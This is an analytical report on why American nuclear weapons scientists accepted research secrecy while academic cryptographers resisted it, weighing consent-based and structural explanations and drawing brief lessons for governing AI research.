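# Researchers' consent to secrecy: why nuclear scientists accepted classification, why cryptographers did not, and what this means for AI

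## What secrecy asks of researchers, and the two cases that differ

Research secrecy means keeping scientific findings from everyone except people an authority has approved to see them. Companies practice it to protect their products, and governments mostly for military reasons. The United States government has tried to impose it on nuclear physics and cryptography (the study of making and breaking codes), two fields whose university researchers were used to publishing freely. Nuclear scientists accepted it, but cryptographers did not.

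Since 1946, American nuclear weapons scientists have worked under a law whose controls on information, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, went beyond any that Congress imposed before or afterwards. They largely complied. Academic cryptographers faced milder demands but resisted them more. Officials wanted them to show papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, and export rules required a license to send encryption software or technical data out of the country. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) begins its account of the dispute with a 1977 engineering symposium. Over the next two decades, cryptographers and their allies among programmers published, protested and sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption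 Export Controls*, the government announced in September 1999 that it would allow exports of encryption of any strength to most foreign users after a technical review.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book on American nuclear secrecy is the subject of Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), writes that secrecy around the bomb "was always controversial and contested". Still, the system of secrecy survived the weapons scientists' objections but not the cryptographers', which raises the question of how much the researchers' own views of the rules explain the difference.

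AI has raised the question again. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the nuclear law as a precedent for classifying AI research. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

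### Restrictions that researchers sign

Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. According to Kosar's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (2009), American presidents have set most of the rules by executive order since 1940. *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009) has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. Cryptology is one of the subjects that officials may classify. But on any subject, they may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it, and they may not classify basic research with no clear relation to national security. The order therefore doesn't cover a cipher that a professor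 invents on a university salary without a government contract.

People inside the classification system have agreed to be there, at least on paper. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* lists three conditions for seeing classified information: a security clearance, which follows a background investigation; a signed nondisclosure agreement; and a "need to know" the particular information to do the job. The U.S. Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* commits the signer never to divulge classified information to an unauthorized person. The duty outlasts the job and ends only if an official releases the signer in writing. A signer who breaches the agreement can lose the clearance, the job and any royalties from the disclosure, and can also face criminal prosecution.

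The need-to-know condition is the everyday form of compartmentalization, which limits workers to the information they need for their own tasks. Quist writes that the wartime bomb project limited the amount of information as well as the subject, so people could have only as much as their function required. Compartmentalization works only on insiders, because it relies on withholding access. It also makes it hard for many of them to judge the secrecy they work under, since a chemist who sees one step of a process, for example, may not know what the process is for.

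In prepublication review, a writer submits a manuscript to an authority that may request or require changes before publication. It is compulsory for many former intelligence employees. The Intercept (2019) described a system that handled thousands of submissions under vague rules that varied by agency, with some reviews taking years. Agencies impose the requirement through their own agreements; the standard nondisclosure agreement does not include it, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

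### Restrictions on people who signed nothing

Restricted Data is the legal category that Congress created for nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, with no official decision needed. Specialists call it "born classified". Quist points out that a private person could originate Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it without a clearance. According to Physics World, even scientists in allied countries could in principle break the rule.

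The government has rarely used this power over outsiders. Under 1998 regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify a private person's work, and must do so personally and in writing. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, and counts only one lawsuit, in 1979, against a private party who refused to comply. Most weapons scientists held clearances anyway, so the law bound them to secrecy in addition to the agreements they had signed.

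Secrecy orders forbid an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the patent commissioner must issue one when a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. In peacetime the order lapses after a year unless the agency asks to renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but faces up to two years in prison for publishing anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page reports that orders range in severity from a ban on export to full classification, and that 6,471 were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024.

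Few of these orders fall on people with no tie to the government. The yearly figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* add up to 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 76 were "John Doe" orders, the kind imposed on private inventors, and the NSA sponsored two of the 674. The orders apply only to patent applications, so a researcher who publishes a paper and never applies for a patent can't receive one.

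Encryption export controls applied to researchers whether or not they had signed anything. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) called controls on cryptography and related technical data "a pillar of national cryptography policy". For years the government kept encryption software on the same list as weapons. An American could write and use such software within the country but needed a license to export it. Because foreigners read journals and attend conferences, export rules could also restrict publication. Mark and Scher recount that Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project, argued in court that the rules kept him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it.

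Officials also tried voluntary prepublication review. *A 'threat' to free research*, in The Christian Science Monitor, described a 1981 plan under which researchers and journals would seek NSA approval for papers on cryptography, though the researchers had signed no agreement requiring it.

The signature matters because it affects what the government can do to someone who disobeys. The government can withdraw an insider's clearance without going to court, but it needs a court order to stop an outsider from publishing. American judges presume that such an order, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to get one. Some criminal laws, however, apply to insiders and outsiders alike. One of the statutes in the government's briefing booklet makes it a crime for any person to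 knowingly and willfully publish classified information about American codes. That law covers an outsider who obtains and publishes a government secret, but not one who works out something similar independently.

### How encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. In secret-key encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key, which they must first find a safe way to share. The Data Encryption Standard, a secret-key system the US government adopted in the 1970s, had a key of 56 bits, or binary digits. Every added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 56 bits allow about 72 quadrillion. An eavesdropper with enough computing power can try them all, so arguments about encryption policy were often about key length. Public-key encryption, which academic researchers made public in the 1970s, uses a pair of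 keys. The receiver publishes one, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the other private to unlock it, so two people who have never met can communicate securely. The method depends on calculations that are much easier to do than to undo. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product becomes far harder as the numbers grow. Both kinds of encryption are mathematics, and a competent programmer can turn a published description into working software on an ordinary computer.

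### Dates

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Physicists in the United States first try to arrange the withholding of results on uranium fission | Quist |
| 1940 | President Roosevelt issues the first executive order on classification | Kosar |
| 1942 | The Army takes over the atomic bomb project | Quist |
| 1946 | Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act | Quist |
| 1951 | Congress passes the Invention Secrecy Act | Federation of American Scientists |
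| 1954 | Congress rewrites the Atomic Energy Act, opening more information to industry and other countries | Quist |
| 1977 | An engineering symposium becomes the focus of a dispute over academic cryptography | Wallerstein |
| 1979 | The government sues to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and later drops the case | Quist |
| 1981 | A study group proposes voluntary NSA review of cryptography papers | The Christian Science Monitor |
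| 1996 | A federal district court rules for Bernstein | Mark and Scher |
| 1996 | The president moves nonmilitary encryption from the arms-export rules to the Commerce Department | Congressional Research Service |
| 1999 | The government announces exports of any key length to most users | Congressional Research Service |
| 2026 | President Trump signs the order on early access to advanced AI models | Washington Technology |

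### What it means for secrecy to hold

Secrecy holds when restricted information stays out of unauthorized hands for as long as the people who restricted it intend. Declassifying a document on schedule is therefore not a failure of secrecy, but secrecy does fail if a foreign laboratory rediscovers the contents ten years early, even if nobody broke a rule. Under the 2009 order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a fact can be in the newspapers and remain officially secret. This makes a document's legal marking a poor guide to whether secrecy held.

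It also matters who the information is kept from. Quist calls the bomb project one of the best-kept secrets of the Second World War, and few people even at high levels of government knew its purpose before Hiroshima. Yet news of Soviet espionage aimed at atomic information broke early in 1946. The project had been kept secret from the American public but, at least in part, not from the Soviet Union, which would soon be the United States' most important rival.

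Researchers can make secrecy fail without spying. They can refuse to join a secret program, which deprives it of their skills and leaves them free to work on similar problems outside. Those without clearance can publish results they found themselves, and those already inside can leak. Both groups can try to get the rule repealed through courts, Congress or public pressure. Weapons scientists who had signed secrecy agreements could refuse, resign or lobby within limits, but open publication would have been a crime. Academic cryptographers could publish in the United States while fighting the export rules in court.

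### Three possible explanations, and the trouble with compliance

One possible reason for the difference is perceived justification, the researchers' own judgment that release would do serious harm and that secrecy would prevent it. Researchers may doubt either part. A physicist may agree that a bomb design is dangerous but think secrecy is pointless because a rival will work it out anyway. A cryptographer may doubt the harm itself, since the encryption that hides a spy's messages also protects a bank's.

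Another is the openness norm, the expectation among scientists that colleagues will share findings so that others can check and use them. An advisory committee at the National Science Foundation, which funded much of this work, called the 1981 review plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission of furthering basic research. But physicists had the norm too, which is why Quist describes their early decision to hold back papers as extraordinary. If the norm explains the cryptographers' resistance, something must have outweighed it among the physicists.

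Researchers' consent to secrecy also depends on whether they trust government officials to be honest about their reasons and competent to judge what needs hiding. The NSA had its own interest in the cryptography dispute, because better codes abroad would be harder for it to break. A researcher who knew this had to decide how much weight to give the agency's warnings.

None of these is easy to isolate with two cases. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium and very large plants, which governments can guard, whereas encryption needs a computer. Weapons scientists mostly worked for the government or its contractors, while the cryptographers who resisted mostly did not. Either difference might explain much of the contrast, even if the two groups had held the same opinions.

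This report seeks to explain buy-in, meaning researchers' willing compliance with a restriction beyond what fear or pay alone would produce. Buy-in is also hard to detect, because obedience looks much the same whatever the motive. A signed nondisclosure agreement is weak evidence of it. The Information Security Oversight Office tells employees that they may take reasonable time to consider the form, but that they may not change its wording and can be removed from their jobs for refusing to sign. Scientists who object to secret work also tend to leave or never apply, so a survey of a weapons laboratory would find considerable support for secrecy even if most physicists outside disapproved.

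Better evidence comes from cases where researchers could have refused secrecy with little risk to themselves. American physicists withheld papers on fission in 1940, before any law required it. Cryptographers faced a comparable choice under the voluntary review plan of 1981, which they could reject without risking a clearance or a job.

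## The view that secrecy depends on the consent of those bound by it

One explanation for the physicists' restraint in 1940 is that authority normally rests on people's willingness to obey, with force only as a supplement. On this view, secrecy in research holds only while researchers consider it legitimate, meaning they believe that whoever made the rule had the right to make it and made it fairly.

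### Why force and pay may not be enough

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). He defined power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance, whereas authority requires at least a minimum of voluntary submission. He had in mind largely the staff who carry out a ruler's orders. If only pay and advantage tie them to the ruler, the arrangement is "relatively unstable", presumably because a better offer can end it. Habit and personal loyalty help, but Weber thought that even these, added to self-interest, were not reliable enough. Rulers therefore also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy, which may rest on tradition, on devotion to an exceptional leader or on law, the main basis claimed for modern secrecy rules.

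Weber acknowledged that people also obey out of opportunism or helplessness. A ruler with loyal guards can even stop trying to appear legitimate to everyone else. But the ruler still depends on the guards' loyalty, and scientists who build a state's weapons are more like the guards than the subjects.

Tom Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) reviews what psychologists and criminologists have since learned about threats of punishment. Punishment does reduce rule-breaking, but the effect is usually weak. People respond most to how likely they think they are to be caught, then to the speed of punishment, and least to its severity. Tyler cites an estimate that the perceived risk of being caught has little or no effect until it reaches about 30 percent. Authorities struggle to keep it that high. One publicized crackdown on drunk driving reduced offenses only until drivers realized that the real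 risk was still low.

Threats can also "crowd out" better motives, so that people who once followed a rule on principle begin to consider only the penalty for breaking it. An authority that has relied on threats must then keep paying for surveillance. But Tyler reports that rewards influence behavior at work more than punishments do, which is awkward for the consent view because most researchers are paid a salary.

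### Tyler's Chicago study

Tyler's best-known evidence comes from a survey in Chicago, published in 1990 as *Why People Obey the Law*. According to Hamilton's review of the book, *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984 and spoke to each for about 25 minutes. A year later they re-interviewed a random subset of 804. To study the effects of experience, Tyler used only residents who had dealt with the police or courts and had a stake in the outcome, 652 in the first wave and 291 in the second.

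The study compared three possible influences on whether people obeyed everyday laws: their estimate of the risk of punishment, their belief that the authorities were entitled to obedience (legitimacy), and their own sense of right and wrong. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler reports that morality had the strongest influence, followed by legitimacy and then fear of punishment. Morality and legitimacy each mattered even after Tyler took the risk of punishment into account. Hamilton explains that Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. The ranking is a warning for secrecy rules, because a scientist who thinks it wrong to withhold a discovery has the strongest of the three motives for breaking them.

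Tyler traced legitimacy mainly to fair procedure. People want a chance to tell their side, neutral decisions based on facts, respectful treatment, and honest officials who consider their needs. These things often matter more to them than winning. In Chicago's traffic court, judges commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up, because they considered the trip punishment enough. Tyler found that these defendants were angry because they had wanted a hearing.

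Hamilton admired the study but warned that its statistical models were "theories, not facts", because other models might fit the same answers. The results from the repeat interviews, which drew on the smallest samples, most needed replication.

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 later studies of this kind, covering 95 samples. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fair treatment and legitimacy correlated at .47, but legitimacy and compliance at only .14. In the seven samples that researchers followed over time, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance was .225, or .19 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished.

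Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Legitimacy therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in compliance across all the studies, and about 5 percent in those that followed people over time. Tyler calls deterrence weak partly because, in Robert MacCoun's review of research on drug use, the perceived risk of punishment explained about 5 percent of the variation. The two 5 percent figures come from different people and different offenses, so comparing them can't show which motive is stronger. Evidence that legitimacy matters more than fear has to come from studies that measured both in the same people, as the Chicago survey did. Tyler writes that later work on police, courts and everyday law has widely replicated the survey's result.

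Critics also doubt that fair treatment causes obedience. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, updated a skeptical 2017 essay and still found too little evidence that policies that make policing fairer also make people more law-abiding. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, questioned the earlier step, from fair treatment to legitimacy, and found it still unclear whether police fairness builds legitimacy among young offenders. Walters and Bolger describe a 2013 review by Mazerolle and colleagues, in which training police to treat the public more fairly improved compliance and cooperation but left beliefs about legitimacy unchanged. If so, fairness may work in a different way from the one Tyler proposed. In a thesis using a randomized trial in Scotland and several online experiments,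 however, Posch concluded that the causal evidence does support a central role for fair treatment.

### Levi's contingent consent

The political scientist Margaret Levi's *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) covers more than two hundred years of policy in six democracies on military service, which demands much more of people than secrecy does. Levi argues that citizens are more likely to comply when they think the government makes and carries out its policies fairly, and when they believe other citizens are doing their share. This is contingent consent, which people can withdraw if those conditions fail.

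The theory allows for punishment. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, describes a trustworthy government as one that keeps its promises, has fair processes, and can and will punish free-riders. The prospect of punishment reassures willing citizens that others won't take advantage of them. Levi calls obedience "quasi-voluntary" when a law carries penalties but people obey it out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. A weapons scientist who could go to prison for disclosing secrets, but who also thinks the rule is fair, would fit this description. Levi adds that being trustworthy is not enough to make a government legitimate, because people must also accept its justification for what it does.

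*A Weapon Against War* (Levi and DeTray, 1992) sets out when consent to military service turns into refusal. It distinguishes people whose refusal depends on circumstances from conscientious objectors, who would refuse any war whatever the consequences, and from opportunists, who simply want to avoid service. People in the first group refuse only if they think the war is bad, distrust the government's promises or fairness, or see other citizens refusing. They must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing.

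In the First World War, 64,700 of about 24 million American registrants, or 0.27 percent, claimed to be conscientious objectors. The army took in 20,873 men whose claims local boards had accepted and sent them to training camps, where some suffered abuse. About 80 percent soon gave up their objection. Among those who refused all service, courts-martial sentenced 142 to life in prison and 17 to death, though the government commuted the death sentences. In the Second World War, civilian courts tried such men and could sentence them to at most five years. Yet only about 0.2 percent of registrants asked for exemption. Refusal did not become more common when the penalties became lighter, as Levi and DeTray would expect if most people must doubt a war before they refuse to fight in it. The two wars differed in many other ways, however, and the 80 percent who gave up their objection in the camps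 show that pressure can work well. Levi and DeTray also suggest that once many citizens doubt a war, the consequences of objecting may explain nearly all of the variation in how many object.

### Why research is hard to police

A security officer can lock up documents, search bags and record who enters a building, but can't see what a physicist remembers or hear what the physicist tells an old classmate over dinner. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a guide for researchers in public health law, write that coercion does not work when the government cannot effectively monitor and sanction people. If officials traced one indiscreet remark in fifty, the risk of being caught would be 2 percent, far below the 30 percent threshold, and on Tyler's account a longer prison sentence would deter little more. Tyler (2009) writes in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* that so many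 people illegally copy music and films that effective regulation is very difficult. Copying a song, like repeating a research result, passes on information with little effort and is easy to hide.

Officials also depend on researchers to tell them what needs to be kept secret. Even with "born classified" nuclear information, the person who creates it is the first to know it exists. If that person doesn't report a dangerous result, or doesn't recognize the danger, officials can't protect it. Officials therefore need researchers' active help as well as their obedience. Tyler argues that threats can sometimes compel obedience but do not motivate voluntary cooperation.

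Secrecy can also fail because of a single person, whereas a tax office can do well if 95 percent of people pay. If each person who knows a secret has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 10 percent among 100 people and 63 percent among 1,000. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who know enough to matter, and buy-in reduces the chance that each of them talks. If Levi is right, the chances are not in fact independent, because one visible breach makes other people more willing to follow.

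The argument from weak monitoring applies to private talk, anonymous leaks and silence about new results. It applies much less to open publication, since a paper normally carries its author's name. The government's main obstacle to blocking open publication was the presumption against prior restraint.

### What the view predicts

If consent sustains secrecy, researchers should comply more readily when they had a say in the rules, when officials give reasons, and when they can appeal. Two physicists who fear a weapon equally should behave differently if only one trusts the officials in charge. The subject of the research should matter too. Tyler and Mentovich write that people contest a law's legitimacy more when it restricts something that is not inherently wrong and may benefit the person doing it. Publishing fits that description, since scientists build careers on it. They also note that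 the case for smoking bans became more compelling once people recognized the harm to nonsmokers. By the same reasoning, officials should find it easier to win consent for hiding a bomb design than for hiding a cipher.

If secrecy depends on consent, the insiders most likely to leak should be those who have decided that officials lied to them, broke a promise or used secrecy to cover up wrongdoing. If fear and pay were what kept people quiet, leaks would come instead from those who expect to get away with it or who have a buyer. Insiders should also resent a system in which senior officials disclose secrets freely while junior staff go to prison, because it violates Levi's condition that others do their share.

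Once compliance starts to fail, it will probably fail quickly. Researchers who withhold results make a sacrifice, which is pointless if a respected colleague publishes without consequence or a foreign laboratory announces the same finding. Each defection then gives everyone else less reason to hold back. Harsher penalties may then reduce compliance further. Tyler describes authorities who alienate a community with sanctions, get less compliance than they expected, and respond with more severe sanctions because they have lost the trust that cooperation would require.

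The view would be hard to defend if secrecy held for decades among researchers who thought the rules unjust and could safely have broken them. Its defenders also have to explain why weapons scientists largely complied after the war, why cryptographers did not, and how far Soviet programs kept their secrets when their scientists had little say. Apparent consent among those who remain in a program isn't enough to confirm the view, because objectors tend to leave.

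### Do findings about drivers and conscripts apply to scientists?

Walters and Bolger's studies covered drivers, taxpayers, students and prisoners, and measured compliance with ordinary law. Much of the evidence is self-reported. Someone who wants to appear respectable may tell an interviewer both that they never speed and that the police deserve obedience, which produces a correlation even if belief and behavior don't affect each other. People who have leaked a secret have more reason to lie about it than people who have parked illegally.

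Levi's evidence is better in this respect, because it includes what people did when the stakes were high. But the army knows when a conscript fails to appear, so military service can't test the claim that consent matters most where nobody is watching. Hamilton suggests that Tyler's model may fit only stable, prosperous democracies, because fair procedures may not satisfy people who are short of food. A scientist who loses credit for a life's work might be just as hard to satisfy with a fair hearing.

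Defenders can reply that studies of ordinary law understate the importance of legitimacy for secrecy, because the police can catch speeding drivers but security officers rarely overhear a conversation. This is plausible, but Walters and Bolger did not test whether legitimacy matters more when detection is less likely. The nearest evidence is a 1997 study by Paternoster and colleagues, which Tyler cites. People who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when officers were mostly absent. Walters and Bolger record a small correlation, .08, for that study.

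A stronger reply is that consent and coercion can work together. Tyler cites an experiment in which police officers trained to treat people fairly patrolled high-crime areas in large numbers. Crime fell and the legitimacy of the police rose. On this account, a government can guard its laboratories and prosecute leakers without losing its researchers' goodwill if they think it does so fairly. The government also needs approval only from the people who know enough to give the secret away and those whose skills it can't replace.

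## The view that employers, law and force hold secrecy in place without consent

The people who know enough to give a secret away usually work for the government that wants it kept, or for its contractors. The structural view of secrecy is that the government therefore doesn't need their approval. If the state is the only employer in a specialty, owns the laboratories and materials, and can end a career by withdrawing a clearance, scientists will comply whatever they think of the rules. Many will also sincerely approve of the rules, but on this view their approval is mostly a by-product of their situation, and the secrets would be about as safe without it.

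### A single employer

An American nuclear weapons designer who dislikes secrecy can't move to a competitor, as a chemist at a drug company can, because the government is the only lawful customer and controls the plutonium. According to an essay in Inference, by 1957 nobody could work in a technical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, without the highest level of clearance. Anyone who refused secrecy had to give up weapons design, so some of the staff who appeared to accept the rules may have followed them only to keep their jobs.

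The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The Los Alamos Study Group, an antinuclear organization, reproduces passages from his book in which Donald King, a former laboratory administrator, recalls that most employees joined because they needed work and the pay was good. King believed most had never thought much about whether the work was moral. He had quit and joined the antinuclear movement, so his account is not neutral. If he is right, though, many employees had neither consented nor objected in Levi's sense, because they never asked whether the government's demands were fair.

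Weapons physicists' dependence had limits, since they could leave to teach at a university. But they still had to keep the secrets they already knew, and they could not continue their weapons work there, because the university had no bomb program.

### Losing a clearance

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, older convictions that he had not disclosed, and a drinking problem. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him without waiting for its own appeals board to rule. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The Court wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance and that officials may refuse one for reasons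 unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. In *Skees v. Department of the Navy* (1989), the Federal Circuit added that an employee could not contest whether the job needed a clearance.

Courts and officials often cite *Egan* in support of almost unchecked presidential power over secrets. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress examined more than 180 decisions that discuss the case and found that people often misread it, because it arose from a narrow dispute about one board's powers under a statute (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). In practice, according to Gilchrist (2017), clearance officials know that no one will ever review their decisions. This is slightly overstated, since the Navy's own appeals board eventually considered Egan's case.

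Egan was not a scientist, and nobody accused him of leaking. But the government can use the same power against scientists, as it did in 1954 against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. This power also partly answers the objection that secrecy is too hard to police, because an official can withdraw a clearance if he doubts that someone will keep secrets, without having to prove, as a prosecutor must, that the person disclosed one. The threat of losing a clearance probably works better against open dissent than against private talk, which is harder to detect. It may therefore better explain why insiders rarely criticize the rules than why they follow them.

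Jahoda and Cook (1952), in *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, recorded how this kind of fear spreads. They interviewed 70 professional employees of the federal government and 15 university teachers about the loyalty and security investigations of the early Cold War. Respondents described harm that began long before any verdict. One elderly woman became violently ill while she waited more than a year for a board to clear her. Others described lawyers' fees and colleagues who remained suspicious afterwards, and a few advised anyone who sensed a coming charge to find another job rather than pay to contest it. One man started taking an earlier bus to work because the regular riders on his usual one discussed politics. An outsider could easily have mistaken such silence for agreement. Jahoda and Cook warned that their sample was unrepresentative, and the investigations were largely a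 search for communists, not for people careless with secrets.

The threat of prosecution matters most for people who no longer need a clearance, such as retired scientists. If the threat works, prosecutors seldom have to carry it out, so a lack of trials does not show that people believe in the rules.

### Selection of the willing

Selection can produce strong majority support within a laboratory without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 physicists approve of secret weapons work and 500 object, and that 60 percent of those who approve take jobs at a weapons laboratory but only 10 percent of those who object do. The laboratory then employs 300 people who approve and 50 who object. A survey there would find 86 percent support, even though the profession is evenly divided.

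Employers also select. A high-ranking official told Jahoda and Cook that people in the department rejected applicants if they had the "vaguest doubt" that the applicant was a conservative, and told those they rejected only that someone else had the job. But Gusterson found in *Nuclear Rites* that a number of Livermore's scientists were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, so the result was not always political uniformity. Perhaps physicists selected themselves by their views on nuclear weapons, which don't always follow from their other politics.

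A laboratory that hires only people willing to accept secrecy does have their consent. But even if defenders of the consent view are right that only willing people keep secrets reliably, a government with plenty of applicants can hire such people without persuading the rest. This protects a secret only if those who stay away can't do the same work elsewhere. A physicist who turned down Los Alamos had no plutonium to work with, while a mathematician who turned down the NSA could still design ciphers.

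### Agreement that comes after compliance

Two of the federal employees Jahoda and Cook approached refused to be interviewed. One didn't know whether the government approved of the study, and the other thought it improper for someone in the State Department to answer. Jahoda and Cook suggest that the same person may pass through both attitudes, first following a new standard because others impose it and, after long exposure, coming to experience compliance as "voluntary". Gusterson describes something similar at Livermore, where recruits' beliefs, vocabulary and even fears changed as they became weapons scientists.

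Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tested when people accept a restriction and when they resist it. They told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some students then read that the lower limits would definitely become law, and others read that the limits would become law if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Students who thought the law was certain viewed the limits more favorably than students who read about no such law, and those who thought it might fail viewed them less favorably. Both effects came from frequent drivers, who had something to lose. In a second experiment, with 258 Americans, people facing a ban on using a phone while driving said that doing so mattered less to them if the ban was certain and more if it was uncertain. A ban in India had neither effect. Laurin explained in the Association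 for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that fighting a fixed rule is pointless, but that wanting the forbidden thing more is useful motivation when there is a chance of winning.

*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) supports the same conclusion with much more data. It used surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with another 4,629, and found that people resisted policies more before they took effect than afterwards. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits, according to Becker (2025). People concentrate on what they will lose before a rule begins, and notice more of the benefits to society once they live with it.

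Not every experiment fits the consent view. In *Turning Restriction Into Change* (2019), mandatory versions of an environmental initiative did not provoke significantly more resistance than a voluntary one. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (2015) fits less well, because legitimate and illegitimate restrictions provoked similar resistance, though participants only imagined them. Driving more slowly is also a small sacrifice compared with never publishing a discovery. Laurin and colleagues expect that people will not rationalize a restriction that is too sudden or abhorrent.

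### Why cryptographers could refuse

On the structural view, cryptographers resisted secrecy because the government had less power over them than over weapons scientists. They could work at a university on an ordinary computer, without a clearance or a signed agreement. They also had potential customers besides the government. The National Research Council noted that banks had come to rely on encryption for electronic transfers of money. According to the council, the government's means of influencing cryptography, apart from export controls, included research funding, its own purchases, technical standards and public persuasion. These could make a cryptographer's work harder, but none was as powerful as the threat to a weapons scientist's clearance. The council concluded that export rules could slow the spread of encryption products but not the spread of knowledge.

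Laurin's experiments suggest that even the two groups' opinions may have followed from the legal restrictions they faced. The Atomic Energy Act was settled law by the time most weapons scientists started work, which gave them reason to come to accept it. Cryptographers faced a voluntary review plan and export rules that a court might strike down, so they had reason to value publication more. If so, each group might have held the other's opinions if it had worked in the other's field. No one has tested this, and the two groups would also have differed if cryptographers simply had better reasons to object.

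Policy researchers disagree about whether AI resembles nuclear science or cryptography. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, several of which treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium because governments could track and restrict them. Critics reply that AI is hard to detect and that organizations other than governments develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes tracking chips and banning some research, with interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Whistleblowers come forward only if some researchers want the ban to work, so even this plan depends on some researchers' consent.

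### Reasons that outsiders cannot see

Some officials have argued that secrecy can't depend on researchers' agreement, because researchers without clearances can't judge whether it is needed. Bobby Inman, a former head of the NSA who was then deputy director of the CIA, made this argument in a 1982 article that the National Research Council quotes. Researchers had complained that the government had not made its case for holding back publications. Inman called this reasoning "circular and unreasonable", since the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself. To explain why a paper on ciphers would do harm, for example, the NSA might have to reveal whose messages it was reading. Those targets could then change their codes, as Libya did after the press reported in 1986 that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin.

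The National Research Council's committee replied that people who suspect officials of using secrecy to hide bad policy can't check a claim like Inman's, which makes it "essentially a plea for trust". Trust in officials is one of Levi's conditions for consent, so Inman's argument doesn't remove the need for consent.

The committee could also test the claim. Thirteen of its 16 members had clearances and heard classified briefings, and they agreed that the secret details, though important in specific cases, were "not essential to the big picture" of cryptography policy. They couldn't tell whether an agency had withheld something, but the agencies had strong reason to make their best case. The finding concerned policy as a whole in 1996, so Inman could still have been right about a particular paper in 1982.

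Even if Inman was right that officials shouldn't need researchers' agreement, the NSA did need it. A government that can compel silence loses little when researchers doubt its warnings, but the NSA had no such power over most academic cryptographers and had to ask them to cooperate.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Because both views predict quiet laboratories in ordinary times, the useful evidence comes from unusual situations.

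| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Researchers whom the state can neither punish nor reward withhold results anyway | Consent |
| Insiders defy a rule they consider unfair, at great cost to themselves | Consent |
| Leaks increase after officials lose credibility, while penalties stay the same | Consent |
| Staff who think the rules unjust, and could safely break them, do so once they have another employer | Structure |
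| Recruits begin to approve of secrecy only after they join | Structure |
| Researchers resist a rule while it might fail and accept it once it is settled, though officials have become no more trustworthy | Structure |

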